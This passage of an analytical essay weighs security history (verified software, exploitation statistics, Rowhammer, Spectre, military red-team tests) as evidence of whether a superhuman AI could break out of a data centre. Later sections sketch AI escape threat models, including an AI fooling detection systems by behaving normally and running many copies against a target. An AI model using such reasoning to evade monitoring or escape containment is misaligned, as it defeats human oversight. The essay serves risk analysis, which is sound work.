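We can't use these eight systems to estimate how often strong security claims hold up, because people remember them for their reputations. A fairer method is to choose a category of systems by how they were built, then count the flaws in each system. Researchers have done something like this for formally verified programs, which, like seL4, come with a computer-checked proof.

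One of the oldest examples is CompCert, a compiler, which is a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. Researchers built a tool called Csmith that writes random programs and checks whether compilers translate them correctly. Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two most widely used C compilers, but none in the verified parts of CompCert, according to *QED at Large* (2020). The team spent about six processor-years looking for one. Csmith did find bugs in an unverified part of CompCert and in its model of the hardware. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found the same pattern, with most of the bugs in the unverified last stage, which prints the finished instructions.

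*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. In one system, a user could hide a second command inside a request and make the server return wrong answers to later requests. But in more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although unverified systems of this type have many.

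*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports worse results for proofs in two cryptographic libraries that their developers had advertised as formally verified. It lists 13 vulnerabilities, one of which caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Nine were in unverified code, but four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. A week after the first version of the study appeared, the libraries' developers responded with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). It says that they have always explained the limits of their methods to users, and that they had begun rewriting their documentation to make the guarantees more precise.

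In the most recent test, AI both built and attacked the software. AI agents had written lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how the blogger then had Anthropic's Claude attack lean-zip without telling Claude about the proofs. Claude ran 105 million automated tests with deliberately malformed input. They revealed a buffer overflow in the software that runs all programs written in the language Lean, and a crash in an unverified part of lean-zip. The verified code had no memory errors.

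| Software | Search | Flaws outside the verified part | Flaws inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Six processor-years of random tests | Some | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | Over eight months of review and testing | 16 | 0 |
| Two cryptographic libraries | Case study | 9 | 4 |
| lean-zip | 105 million tests | 2 | 0 |

The last two columns aren't strictly comparable because Fonseca and colleagues count specification mistakes as outside the verified part, while Kobeissi counts them as inside. Under Fonseca's rule, some of Kobeissi's four would move to the other column.

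Every project in the table had flaws somewhere, so "formally verified" did not mean "free of bugs" for any of them. The narrower claims about what the developers had proved mostly held, but the sample is small and subject to the same selection effects as published attacks. Many of the flaws would also be of little use to an attacker. For example, a flaw that crashes a server when a packet goes missing makes the server unreliable but doesn't give an attacker access to it.

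Judging by the counts, a superhuman attacker would probably do better to attack the parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover than to look for a flaw in the proof. There may be little code to search, since the components where bugs were found in the three distributed systems typically had only a few hundred lines. That also helps defenders, who can test those lines heavily or verify them too. CompCert's developers later verified one of the parts where Csmith had found bugs.

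Web browsers can still be broken after years of security work without proofs. Böhme points out that at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024 one person, Manfred Paul, demonstrated exploits against Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Chrome alone has billions of users and a highly regarded security team. Listing the systems that have held out without mentioning browsers would overstate what money and attention can achieve.

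### What the survivors have in common

The systems that have done best tend to be small, or to have only a small part that must be correct. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and a programmer can write AES in a few hundred. Lockdown Mode removes features, which leaves less for attackers to target. Bernstein, in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, lists eliminating code among his main themes, and concedes that qmail falls short of his own standards for separating its parts. The designers of the HACMS aircraft separated the risky software from the critical software and assumed that attackers would take over the risky software. The security claims made for most of the surviving systems are also narrow, which makes them easier to meet.

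None of this shows that these systems survived because they were small or isolated. The cryptographic libraries that Kobeissi studied had proofs and still contained serious mistakes. Small systems also do less, so they may have fewer users and attract fewer attackers. They would then last longer even if their builders were no more skilful.

HACMS comes closest to an experiment, because the red team attacked the same vehicles before and after the changes. But the researchers also replaced the quadcopter's processor, operating system and programming language when they added proofs. To learn how much the proofs contributed, DARPA would have had to get a second team to rebuild the quadcopter just as carefully without proofs, then give the red team six weeks to attack that version too.

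## How many published attacks are ever used?

The HACMS trials excluded Rowhammer and Spectre, and real attackers seem to rarely use them either. Most published vulnerabilities never appear in a known attack, and some classes of attack have hardly any victims despite many papers about them. If that is because the attacks rarely work outside a laboratory, the record exaggerates the danger. But attackers may have had easier options, in which case a superhuman attacker facing a well-defended target might use methods that other attackers have ignored.

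### Individual vulnerabilities

Researchers and companies record newly found vulnerabilities in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The list is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counted 12,087 new entries for November 2026 by the 21st.

Some of the best evidence on how many published vulnerabilities attackers use comes from the team behind the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free model that estimates the chance of someone exploiting a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) collected reports of exploitation from mid-2016 to the end of 2022, which covered 12,243 of the 192,035 vulnerabilities published by then, or 6.4 per cent.

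The reports came from sensors on companies' networks and from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to be attacked. Most of these sensors detect attacks by matching signatures, which are patterns typical of a particular attack, so they miss any attack that has no signature. They are also mainly on devices exposed to the internet, so they would rarely detect an attack by a program already running on the victim's computer, which is how Rowhammer and Spectre usually work, or by someone standing next to a car with a vulnerable keyless lock.

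The true share of vulnerabilities that someone has tried to exploit is therefore probably higher. The share that attackers have exploited successfully could be lower, because the sensors record attempts, including some by researchers. Lists of exploited vulnerabilities also contain mistakes. In *known exploited vulnerabilities kev thoughts part two*, Jericho (2024) traced one entry to a blog post about attacks on other vulnerabilities.

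The best-known list of exploited vulnerabilities comes from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It includes only vulnerabilities that have a fix and matter to the government or critical infrastructure. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, report that it covered about 0.5 per cent of published vulnerabilities in December 2024. They also estimated how many vulnerabilities had ever been exploited by combining each one's past EPSS scores, which estimate the chance of exploitation in the next month. If the chances in successive months are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one exploitation is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). One flaw in a WordPress plug-in never scored above 16 per cent, but its 20 scores combined to 70 per cent.

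The newest count is from the security company VulnCheck, which keeps a broader list than CISA's. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its list in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of the number published in that period.

| Source | Vulnerabilities considered | Exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | 192,035 published by the end of 2022 | 12,243 observed | 6.4% |
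| CISA's list | About 260,000 published by December 2024 | 1,228 listed | 0.5% |
| Mell and Spring, recent | 66,125 published from March 2023 to January 2025 | 1,006 estimated | 1.5% |
| Mell and Spring, all | 273,979 published by January 2025 | 39,925 estimated | 14.6% |
| VulnCheck's list | Those published in the first half of 2026 | 495 added, including older ones | 1.4% |

Much of the spread comes from age, since older vulnerabilities have had more time to attract attackers. Mell and Spring warn that their estimate for all years relies on less accurate scores, so 14.6 per cent may be quite inaccurate. Empirical Security, which now produces EPSS, has published two figures that seem to conflict. *The KEV Paradox* says nobody has observed exploitation of roughly 94 per cent of vulnerabilities, while in a press release (2026) the company says only about 1 in 40 is ever exploited. The second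 figure probably describes a single month, because the company also gives it as the score a random guess would get on its monthly test.

The share has recently fallen, although attackers have not become less active. VulnCheck's count of newly exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10 per cent from the previous half-year, while the number published rose by 45 per cent. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) predicts that the share will keep falling as people find more flaws that nobody bothers to exploit. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, does not calculate this share, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

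AI accounts for some of the new discoveries. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft, which increasingly uses AI to find flaws, fixed a record 974 in its September 2026 update. Attackers were already exploiting two of them. Garrity counted 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent. But somebody had disclosed these flaws, usually so that they could be fixed, whereas an attacker using the same tools would keep its discoveries secret.

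Attackers may never use an exploit, even if it works. VulnCheck's *real world exploit report* (2026) counted exploits for 10,480 vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers, though some of the code was AI-generated and didn't work. In 2025, the company added only about 420 vulnerabilities with 2025 numbers to its list of those that attackers had exploited.

Even the vulnerabilities that are exploited mostly affect few organisations. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of them never turned up in more than 0.02 per cent of organisations. But the few common ones leave almost every organisation exposed. Empirical Security cites a 2022 analysis in which vulnerabilities on CISA's list made up about 1 per cent of those still open, yet 96 per cent of organisations had at least one.

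These shares therefore reflect which flaws attackers choose, not how often they would succeed if they tried the rest. An attacker trying to get into a particular company needs only one flaw that works there.

### Does Rowhammer work outside the laboratory?

No one is publicly known to have used Rowhammer against a real victim in the 12 years since researchers described it. Sceptics say this is because the attack requires so many conditions to be met. Later research has relaxed some of those conditions but not others.

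| Condition | Later research | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the target's hardware and software | Attackers can work out the memory layout by timing, but still need to know the type of chip | Mostly |
| The attacker knows where valuable data sits in memory | Attackers can steer the data to a weak spot | Less than before |
| The target runs the attacker's code | A few attacks use network traffic or a plugged-in device | Usually |
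| The attack has minutes to days to run | Attacks on protected memory can still take hours | Yes |
| The memory doesn't correct flipped bits fast enough | Researchers have beaten error correction on several types of memory | Partly |
| The system doesn't crash | Failed attempts can still shut down the hardware | Yes |
| No redundant computers check each other | None of the attacks discussed here targets such a system | Yes |

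A Rowhammer attack usually requires the target to run the attacker's code, but that code can be a script on a web page. *A Retrospective and Futurespective of Rowhammer Attacks and Defenses on DRAM* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) lists two attacks that need only network traffic. Throwhammer gave the attacker the privileges of a program on the target, but only where the network card could access memory directly. Nethammer could only disrupt the system. *Thunderhammer* (2025) describes an attack from a device plugged into the computer, so the attacker needs physical access instead.

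In 2026 researchers took over whole computers by attacking the memory of Nvidia graphics cards. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, summarises two attacks that worked only with the IOMMU off. The IOMMU is a protection that limits the memory a device can reach, and it is off by default in many computers' start-up settings. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, describe a third attack that worked with the IOMMU on. They first found a weak memory cell, then got the card's software to place a page table there, so they didn't need to find the page tables and hope for a weak cell nearby.

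GPUBreach assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits with each block of data so that it can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but it can fail when three flip. Two cloud companies left ECC off by default on the cards in question because it can slow the cards by up to 10 per cent. Nvidia, however, recommended turning it on to stop Rowhammer.

That advice soon proved inadequate. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to hammer the important rows much harder. With ECC off, they flipped between about 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with at most 758 in earlier attacks on Nvidia cards. Some of the flips fell close enough together to defeat ECC, and they took over a card with ECC on. They also exploited a delay of about ten milliseconds between the card detecting a double flip and shutting down. Other researchers had already beaten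 ECC on three generations of ordinary computer memory.

The attack is easy to notice. About once an hour, it caused an error on the ECC-protected card that ECC couldn't correct, and each one left the card unusable until someone reset it. After nine such errors in the same part of its memory, the card reports that it is defective. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) likewise points out that preparing to bypass ECC causes errors that a computer can detect.

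Some designs remain much harder to attack. A small processor can check its whole memory often and repair single flips before more accumulate. In some safety-critical systems, three computers do the same calculation and vote on the answer. If an attacker has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing the necessary flip in each computer at a given moment, the chance of causing it in at least two at once is about 0.03 per cent. When Lin, Yan and colleagues wrote, no one had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on server chips with a different type of memory, called HBM.

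Further work has mostly helped attackers meet conditions that are engineering problems, such as learning a chip's layout or getting past its error correction, and has helped less with conditions set by the system's design. A machine that never runs outside code and has two others checking its answers is still a very poor target for Rowhammer, however clever the attacker is.

### The Spectre exploit on VirusTotal

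Spectre has come closer to real use. In February 2021 somebody uploaded a working Spectre exploit to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. *Spectre exploits in the "wild"* (2021), a blog post, describes testing the Linux version on a vulnerable computer. Within a couple of minutes, the exploit copied the file of users' password hashes, which an ordinary user isn't allowed to read. There was also a Windows version. None of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal had recognised the exploit as malicious.

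The blogger was right to put "wild" in quotation marks, because there was no evidence that anyone had used the exploit against a victim. It also had serious limits. It had to run on the target computer, supported only a few versions of Linux, and stopped if it detected a particular hardware protection. It apparently relied on a weakness that Linux developers had fixed in 2018. An engineer at Citrix told the blogger that a more sophisticated version could get past the hardware protection, though it would be harder to build.

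Somebody had turned Spectre into a practical tool within about three years, and we know about it only because of a careless upload. That makes the lack of known Spectre attacks less reassuring, but we still don't know whether any have happened.

Patching only partly explains that lack. In *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, Randal (2023) argues that the commonly used defences stop only a small subset of Spectre's variants, even after hundreds of papers. Randal also thinks Spectre was less of a surprise than people assume. It combined known techniques, and a researcher had identified the essential ingredients in the mid-2000s, more than a decade before anyone built the attack, though this didn't lead chip designers to prevent it.

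### Isolated computers and TLS

Researchers have found many ways to get data out of a computer with no network connection, including fan noise, heat, flashing lights and faint radio signals, as well as the disk noises of DiskFiltration. Known malware has rarely needed any of them. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment in a facility cut off from the internet, probably got in on a USB drive. Malware that arrives on a USB drive can often send data out on one too, which is faster than these methods and works over any distance.

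But spies used leaked sound long before academics studied it. Randal recounts that in 1956 Peter Wright of MI5, the British security service, bugged a telephone next to the cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London. The machine's clicks as a clerk entered the day's settings each morning revealed enough for British codebreakers to read the messages. Bugging the room was worth the trouble because the encryption was too hard to break directly.

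Attacks on TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, have also produced many papers and few known victims. Between 2011 and 2016, researchers published BEAST, CRIME, Lucky Thirteen, POODLE, DROWN and others. Many require the attacker to intercept the victim's traffic, and several also require the victim's browser to send a large number of requests. Browser makers and website owners responded to most of them by changing settings or dropping old versions of the protocol.

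Logjam, an attack that researchers published in 2015, may be an exception. They suggested that a government could do one enormous calculation and then use the result to read a large amount of encrypted traffic, and that leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having done so.

Heartbleed shows how quickly attackers act when an attack is easy. Anyone could exploit this flaw by sending a short message to a vulnerable server, and within days of its disclosure someone had used it to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. Criminals wanted the data that TLS protects, so a lack of interest probably doesn't explain why they ignored the harder attacks.

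### Attacks that became routine

Some attacks that once looked academic are now standard. A report for the US Air Force described buffer overflows in 1972. In 1988, the Morris worm used one in the fingerd program to spread across the early internet.

Return-oriented programming caught on faster. The computer scientist Hovav Shacham presented it in 2007, and by 2010 attackers were using it in malicious PDF files. They had good reason to switch because software makers had begun to block the easier method of inserting instructions. The MD5 collision attack also took about three years to go from a 2007 paper to use in Flame.

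Judging by these examples, the 12 years Rowhammer has gone without a confirmed victim, and Spectre's almost nine, are long but not unprecedented. Nobody keeps a list of every attack class that researchers have proposed, and the famous ones are a biased sample, so we can't calculate what share become practical.

### Why do attackers leave some attacks unused?

There are at least four possible explanations, and they have different implications for an attacker with plenty of skilled labour or one that can't get in by easier means.

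| Explanation | An attacker with abundant skilled labour | An attacker with no cheaper route |
|---|---|---|
| The preconditions are too hard to meet | Gains only where more work can meet them | Usually fails, unless it already meets them |
| Cheaper routes exist | Can afford many attacks that others ignore | Turns to the unused attacks, and they often work |
| Defenders patch early | Must find new flaws or exploit known ones before the patch | Gets little from published attacks |
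| Nobody detects the attacks | Uses them more often than attackers already do | Uses them, as skilled attackers already do |

If published attacks go unused because of hard preconditions, their history is good news only for defenders whose systems don't meet those preconditions. A thousand extra engineers could map the memory of an unfamiliar chip, but they couldn't run their code on a computer that accepts no outside code. An attacker that starts with permission to run programs on the target meets Rowhammer's most demanding condition without any extra skill.

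The theory that attackers have easier routes is the most worrying for defenders, because it implies that many neglected attacks would work if someone tried hard enough. There is good evidence that easier methods are still enough for most attackers. Cyentia found that 38 per cent of exploitation attempts targeted vulnerabilities more than ten years old. In the first half of 2026, a third of VulnCheck's additions were in systems for running websites, many of them in WordPress plug-ins. Phishing, which means tricking people into giving up their passwords or running malicious programs, often avoids the need for an exploit, so a criminal has little reason to spend months on Rowhammer.

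Return-oriented programming is the clearest example of attackers adopting a harder method after losing an easier one. It suggests that some attacks are popular today only because they are easy, and that better defences would push attackers towards attacks they now ignore. But it is only one case. A superhuman attacker might also be better at phishing, so it might not need the harder attacks either.

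Early patching explains less than one might hope. In data from the security company Rapid7, 71 per cent of vulnerability exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). VulnCheck's figures look slower, with a median of 80 days between publication and the first evidence of exploitation, but that is still too fast for many organisations. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which the typical company fixed only 15.5 per cent of its open vulnerabilities in a month. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list that turned up in their systems (Sultan, 2026).

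The TLS attacks fit the patching explanation better, because a few browser makers can protect most of the public with one update. Rowhammer fits it badly, because the weakness is in the memory chips and researchers keep getting past the defences.

If the attacks have gone undetected, a superhuman attacker would make them more common, but some of today's best-defended targets would already be losing secrets to them. We would expect evidence to emerge occasionally through leaked documents, stolen tools or memoirs. Wright revealed the bugging of the cipher machine in his autobiography, about three decades after it happened. The Spectre exploit is the kind of evidence we might expect, though a tool built for testing a company's own defences would look much the same. Widespread secret use is less likely, since someone would probably have noticed it by now.

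For Rowhammer, the best explanation seems to be a combination of preconditions that are hard to meet and easier alternatives. An attacker who can already run code on a computer can often take it over through an ordinary software flaw, which is quicker and less likely to crash the computer. A target with very few software flaws, such as one running seL4, would remove that option. If the attacker could run code on such a target and its memory was vulnerable, Rowhammer would be much more attractive than it has been to any criminal so far.

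### The disasters that didn't arrive

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues more broadly from what attackers haven't done. Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, quotes the abstract of Odlyzko's essay "Cybersecurity is not very important". Odlyzko accepts that security breaches are increasing, but says alarm about them is increasing faster. He says that the giant digital catastrophes people had long predicted had not happened, and that society had kept progressing despite its insecure computers, mainly by adapting the methods that protect the physical world. He expects this "chewing gum and baling wire" approach to keep providing adequate security.

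Odlyzko's argument can be true even if almost every system is vulnerable, and it explains why a society full of vulnerable systems can still function. A bank, for example, can survive many thefts if it can trace payments, reverse some of them and prosecute the thieves.

Schneier agrees that things have gone well so far, but worries that this will change as computers gain more control over the physical world and security becomes "a matter of life and death". One reader of the post argued that the worst damage comes from rare events, so a quiet past is weak evidence that they won't happen, and that governments may be keeping access to industrial systems in reserve. Another replied that countries had seldom used such access even during real conflicts, which suggests that few have it. A third pointed out that the essay doesn't rule out a "digital Pearl Harbor".

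Odlyzko is right that people who predicted a catastrophe should explain why it hasn't happened. Part of the explanation may be that past attackers didn't want to cause one. Criminals need working banks and victims who can pay, and governments have to worry about retaliation. The lack of disasters therefore reflects both what those attackers were willing to do and what they were able to do, and we can't infer from it how much was due to a lack of ability.

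## Which past targets and attackers resemble a future AI adversary?

Past attackers had reasons for restraint that an AI might not share, and few of them attacked anything like the data centre an AI might try to leave. To get a probability from history, we have to choose a set of past cases that are similar enough to the new one, which philosophers call a reference class. Different reference classes can give very different probabilities, and nobody has found a rule that always picks the right one.

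### One case, many classes

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 40-year-old customer is to die within ten years. The customer smokes and runs marathons, and smokers and marathon runners die at different rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But he saw that this advice can fail, because we may have good statistics on smokers and on marathon runners but hardly any on people who are both.

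Computer security has the same gap. Suppose that red teams broke 90 of the 100 systems they attacked, while attackers of all kinds broke only 5 of the 100 small, carefully built systems they tried. If ten systems appear in both sets, we can conclude from these figures only that the red teams broke between none and five of those ten, a success rate of 0 to 50 per cent. To narrow that range, someone would have to look up what happened to the ten.

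Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem also affects rival accounts of probability if they are informative enough to guide decisions, although many philosophers have treated it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. Part of Hájek's answer is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance that someone will break into a given computer then depends on which type of computer and which type of attacker we specify. This removes the question of which chance is the true one, but Hájek concedes that we still have to decide which one to act on.

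Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for people who make many predictions, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can see how many of those who smoke and run marathons die, and correct its estimates. Forecasters can't do the same for a superhuman AI's first attack on a data centre, because it would happen only once.

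Forecasters often say they are taking the "outside view" when they use a reference class instead of reasoning about how the particular case works. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) complains that people now use the phrase far too loosely, for everything from deferring to experts to dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. He estimates that only about a fifth of its uses involve a reference class, and thinks the rest benefit from the reputation of reference classes. He would call a comparison with a few loosely similar cases an analogy.

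By that standard, "hackers have always found a way in" is an analogy, while Bernstein's count of 69 post-quantum designs is a proper reference class, though only for new ciphers. A critical reviewer of Kokotajlo's post thought giving up the phrase permanently went too far, because the distinction had often improved the reviewer's own predictions. Another commenter uses the two terms to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms, which is a helpful way to sort the arguments about superhuman attackers. Gwern's point that machines have no "permissions" at the level of circuits is about a mechanism, so it doesn't need a reference class, but an argument from a list of past breaks does.

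### Two kinds of target

Most known successful attacks have been on general-purpose computers, which run programs from many sources, connect to the internet and install frequent updates. Some sceptics, including hardware and software engineers, say a very different kind of target can resist any attacker. A controller in a satellite, for example, may do one job, using a program stored in memory that no software on the device can change. It has no browser or user accounts, and no way to run outside code.

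These engineers ask what an attacker can control, then take away as much of that control as possible. Guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the machine. Network hardware in front of it discards any message with an unexpected format or size and limits how fast the rest can arrive. The machine also rejects any message without cryptographic proof that it came from an approved sender. An attacker elsewhere on the network can't choose any of the messages the machine processes, so extra intelligence helps little.

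This is a good argument about machines that fit the description, but proponents reply that most of the systems that matter don't. A data centre used to develop AI has to run large amounts of constantly changing code, some of it written by the AI. A system that looks for an escaped AI on the internet has to read messages that the AI may have written. It probably also needs regular updates to recognise new models, and an attacker could target the people who write the updates.

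One sceptic responded by sketching such a detection system. A group of computers reads the suspicious traffic, and the designer assumes the attacker may take over some of them. Each can contact a central computer only through a simple, separate device that sends alarms in one fixed format. A compromised computer in the group can therefore raise a false alarm but can't send the central computer an exploit. Each computer in the group also sends a signal 100 times a second to show that it is working, and a person reviews every alarm.

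An attacker might still take over a reader and keep it quiet without interrupting the signal. An AI could also escape notice without hacking anything, by behaving normally enough to fool the detection method, so even a perfectly secure computer would be of little use if it ran a poor detector. The sketch shows that designers can limit what an attacker gains from taking over a complicated machine, as they did in the HACMS aircraft, but not that they can secure the machine itself.

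A specialised system isn't necessarily secure either. US weapons take in data through radio and radar receivers, and attackers may also reach them through other military systems. Yet GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by the US government's audit office, found that several officials thought their weapons were safer than other systems because they usually had no direct internet connection. The satellite controller in the sceptics' example is secure because its designers deliberately removed routes like these, which most weapons designers had not tried to do.

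### Some target or this target

The right reference class also depends on who chose the target. A criminal gang that tries 10,000 companies and gets into 50 may make a lot of money despite failing 99.5 per cent of the time. Its record is a reasonable guide to whether an AI could break into some company somewhere.

To judge whether an AI could get out of a particular data centre, we need cases where the attacker was assigned a target and couldn't switch to an easier one. Military test teams work this way, and so did the HACMS red team. Criminals, contest entrants and academics usually choose their own targets, so we can learn little from their successes about the systems they avoided.

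### What if defenders have AI too?

Today's software may be a poor guide to what a future AI attacker would face, because defenders are using AI to find and fix flaws. How much this helps defenders depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI search has a 60 per cent chance of finding each one. An attacker who searches first can expect to find 60. If the defender searches first and fixes everything it finds, about 40 remain. The attacker can then expect to find 24 of them if the two searches are independent, but none if they always find the same flaws.

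Defenders can therefore gain a lot if they have the same tools as attackers and use them first, but a superhuman attacker may have better tools. Even in the independent case, the attacker has 24 flaws to choose from and may need only one.

Defenders also have to install the fixes. Officials from one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to apply patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Another programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control of its system. By contrast, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a review of the 2023 fiscal year by the Pentagon's independent testing office, reports that the US military's main commands almost always do better in later assessments because each one comes with recommendations.

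The best-run targets will therefore probably be harder to break than similar targets are today. Old equipment will improve much less, and GAO thinks the Pentagon probably has a whole generation of systems whose designers gave too little thought to attacks.

### Five kinds of attacker

Past attackers differ from each other as much as their targets do.

| Attacker | Skill and time | Starting access | Motive | Need for stealth | What an AI might share |
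|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Mixed skill, little time per target | Usually none | Money, from almost any victim | Moderate | The ability to try many targets |
| Academics | Experts with months or years | Often a copy of the target, or permission to run code on it | A publishable result | None | Patience with difficult methods |
| Contest entrants | Experts with weeks or months to prepare | A copy to practise on | Prizes and reputation | None | Practice on copies |
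| Red teams | Professionals, usually with days or weeks | Whatever the rules allow | A report on an assigned target | Varies | A fixed target, perhaps with inside access |
| States | The best teams, with years if necessary | Whatever spies and suppliers can arrange | Secrets or sabotage | High | Large resources and a reason to hide |

An AI's starting position could be quite different from a state's, even if states may seem the obvious match for a superhuman attacker. The Pentagon distinguishes between insiders, who have physical access and permission to use a system; "near-siders", such as visitors touring a ship, who have physical access but no permission; and remote users, who have neither. An AI running in a data centre doesn't quite fit any of these categories, because it has permission to use some of the computers there but can't physically handle them. The distinction can decide whether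 an attack succeeds. GAO described one weapon system that satisfactorily kept out remote users but not insiders or near-siders.

### Military tests

The US government has published some of the few attack success rates that count failed attempts. GAO's *Defense Information Security* (1996) describes a programme in which a Pentagon agency tested military computers by attacking them over the internet. From 1992 the agency made 38,000 attacks, of which 65 per cent succeeded. The organisations under attack detected only 988 of the successful attacks, or about 4 per cent, and reported 267. GAO says that about 1 in 150 successful attacks drew an active response, but its other figures imply about 1 in 93.

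The agency used the tests to estimate that the military suffered about 250,000 real attacks in 1995, although its installations officially reported only 559. The estimate depends on the assumption that defenders notice real attackers about as often as they notice testers.

The 65 per cent rate is for attacks, not computers, so a machine the testers attacked ten times could be counted ten times. The rate is also three decades old. At the time, attackers could often get in by guessing a weak password or by emailing malicious code that the mail program would run with full control of the machine.

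GAO's 2018 review of more recent weapons tests reported that, between 2012 and 2017, testers found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems they tested during development. One team of two people got into a system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and a third made a message appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. The testers mostly used simple methods, and some made no attempt to hide but the operators still didn't notice.

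Officials responsible for some of the weapons complained that the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. The test organisations and the NSA replied that real enemies don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra access helps make up for this. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Testers therefore looked for the easiest way in, and the tests left out some types of attack, such as planting counterfeit parts.

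I think these results are strong evidence that most weapons of that period were easy to attack. They don't show how hard the same weapons would have been to attack after someone fixed the bad passwords. A mission-critical vulnerability also doesn't always give an attacker full control.

Newer results may be better. DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with 40 of 132, or 30 per cent, over the previous nine years (*FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). Cyber vulnerabilities were the main reason the others fell short, but the judgement also covers threats such as physical attack and electronic warfare. If the true rate were still 30 per cent, there would be about a 12 per cent chance of six or more of 12 systems passing, so this is only weak evidence of improvement.

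### Military red teams

In the 2023 fiscal year, red teams attacked networks at nine US military commands and four of the armed services during exercises and related events. DOT&E reports, without giving percentages, that the outer defences held at most of them, but that red teams generally succeeded once they got inside. The second finding is more relevant to an AI that starts inside a network, because such an AI doesn't have to get past the outer defences.

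Military networks are an imperfect stand-in for a data centre designed to contain an AI, since many rely heavily on keeping attackers out. Some commands have started adopting zero trust, an approach that assumes attackers are already inside and protects individual data and systems instead of only the outer boundary. DOT&E saw better results at those commands but had not yet seen a complete implementation.

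DOT&E also says that a persistent adversary is "highly likely to penetrate any defensive perimeter, given enough time". This may be true, but without a time limit it is another of the untestable claims Herley described.

The red teams are weaker than the attackers they imitate. DOT&E warned in its *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal year 2019 of a widening gap between the red teams' abilities and those of hostile states. Three years later, it said that shortages of staff and resources still limited how well the teams could portray such attackers. By 2023 the teams had lost many of their most experienced members, and exercises usually lasted only one or two weeks.

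An understaffed team's successes are better evidence of what a superhuman attacker could do than its failures are. If the team gets into a network in two weeks, a state or a superhuman AI could almost certainly get in too, but a stronger attacker might still succeed where the team fails.

### Pwn2Own and other contests

At the Pwn2Own hacking contests, entrants attack fully updated products in front of judges. In April 2021, only two of the 23 attempts failed outright, both because the exploit didn't work in the time allowed. Several others earned only partial credit, mostly because they used flaws the product's maker already knew about.

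The contest's failure rate of 9 per cent understates how often attackers fail to produce a working exploit, because entrants arrive with exploits they have already built and tested. A team that spends three months on a browser and finds nothing usually doesn't enter. If 200 teams had looked for flaws and only 21 had ended up with a working exploit, about 10 per cent of the teams would have succeeded, but the contest results would still show 21 successes in 23 attempts.

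So Pwn2Own measures how reliably a finished exploit works, not how often experts manage to create one. It does show that someone can break each of these products, which is enough to support a claim about "some target somewhere". FETT came closer to measuring the whole effort because DARPA recorded both the hours researchers spent and the vulnerabilities they found.

Nobody has published a comparable success rate for criminals or states. This is unfortunate, because states are the attackers most like a superhuman AI in skill and resources.

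### What has no precedent?

An AI could run many copies of itself at once. Large groups have attacked the same target, as in the FETT trials, but people can't pass everything they learn directly to a thousand colleagues. The HACMS red team had six weeks for each assessment. A thousand copies working that long would put in about 115 years of work.

Copies may add less than this suggests, because copies of the same model may all overlook the same things. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a way into a system, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 99.99 per cent. But if they all overlooked exactly the same things, the chance would remain 1 per cent however many copies there were. The chance for real AI systems is probably somewhere in between.

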